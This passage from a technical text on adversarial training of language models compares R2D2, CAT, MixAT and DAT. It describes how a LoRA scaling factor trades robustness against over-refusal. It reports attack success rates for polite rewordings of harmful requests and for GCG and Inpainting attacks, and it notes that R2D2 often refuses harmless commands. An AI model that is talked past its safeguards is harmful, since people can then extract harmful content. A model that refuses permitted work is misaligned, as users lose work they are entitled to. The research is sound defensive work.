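Xhonneux and colleagues built two parts of this test, the 40 harmless commands and the polite versions of harmful requests. R2D2 gave harmful answers to 12.5% of the polite requests, compared with 52.5% for Zephyr without a defence. Politeness alone therefore usually failed to get harmful answers from R2D2, even though it worked in the researchers' own conversations with the model. R2D2's more serious problem in this test was refusing harmless commands. The researchers gave no matching figures for blunt harmful requests or polite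 harmless ones, so their results do not isolate the effect of the wording. Testing these two groups would take only one reply per request.

### Choosing a balance after training

A developer who finds that a model refuses too much may not have to retrain it. Scaling the LoRA changes by a factor $\lambda$ weakens or strengthens the effect of the training, for both CAT and MixAT. If a weight was 0.50 and training added 0.08, it becomes 0.54 with $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.60 with $\lambda=1.25$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero restores the original model.

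Dékány and colleagues tested the CAT and MixAT versions of Zephyr with values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25. As $\lambda$ rose, the attack success rate fell faster for MixAT than for CAT. MixAT's general scores were similar to or higher than CAT's at every value. When $\lambda$ was below 1, the scores on some tasks improved slightly.

The weights change in proportion to $\lambda$, but the model's behaviour does not, so each value needs its own test. A sensible procedure is to measure over-refusal and run one or two quick attacks at several values, choose the lowest $\lambda$ that gives enough robustness, and then run the full set of attacks on new requests. Someone who releases an open model should also merge the changes into the main weights, because users can simply not load a defence that comes as a separate file. Merging offers no protection against a user who already has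 the original model.

Scaling also allows a fairer comparison between training methods. One method may look more robust only because it makes the model refuse more, so it helps to adjust each method until the models answer the same share of harmless requests and then compare their ASRs. Hu and colleagues compared methods this way by varying the weight of the KL loss and the number of attack steps during training. At every level of XSTest compliance they tried, DAT resisted Inpainting better than CAT or MixAT with GCG suffixes did. Adjusting $\lambda$ would give a similar curve of ASR against compliance from a single training run, though each point on it would still need testing.
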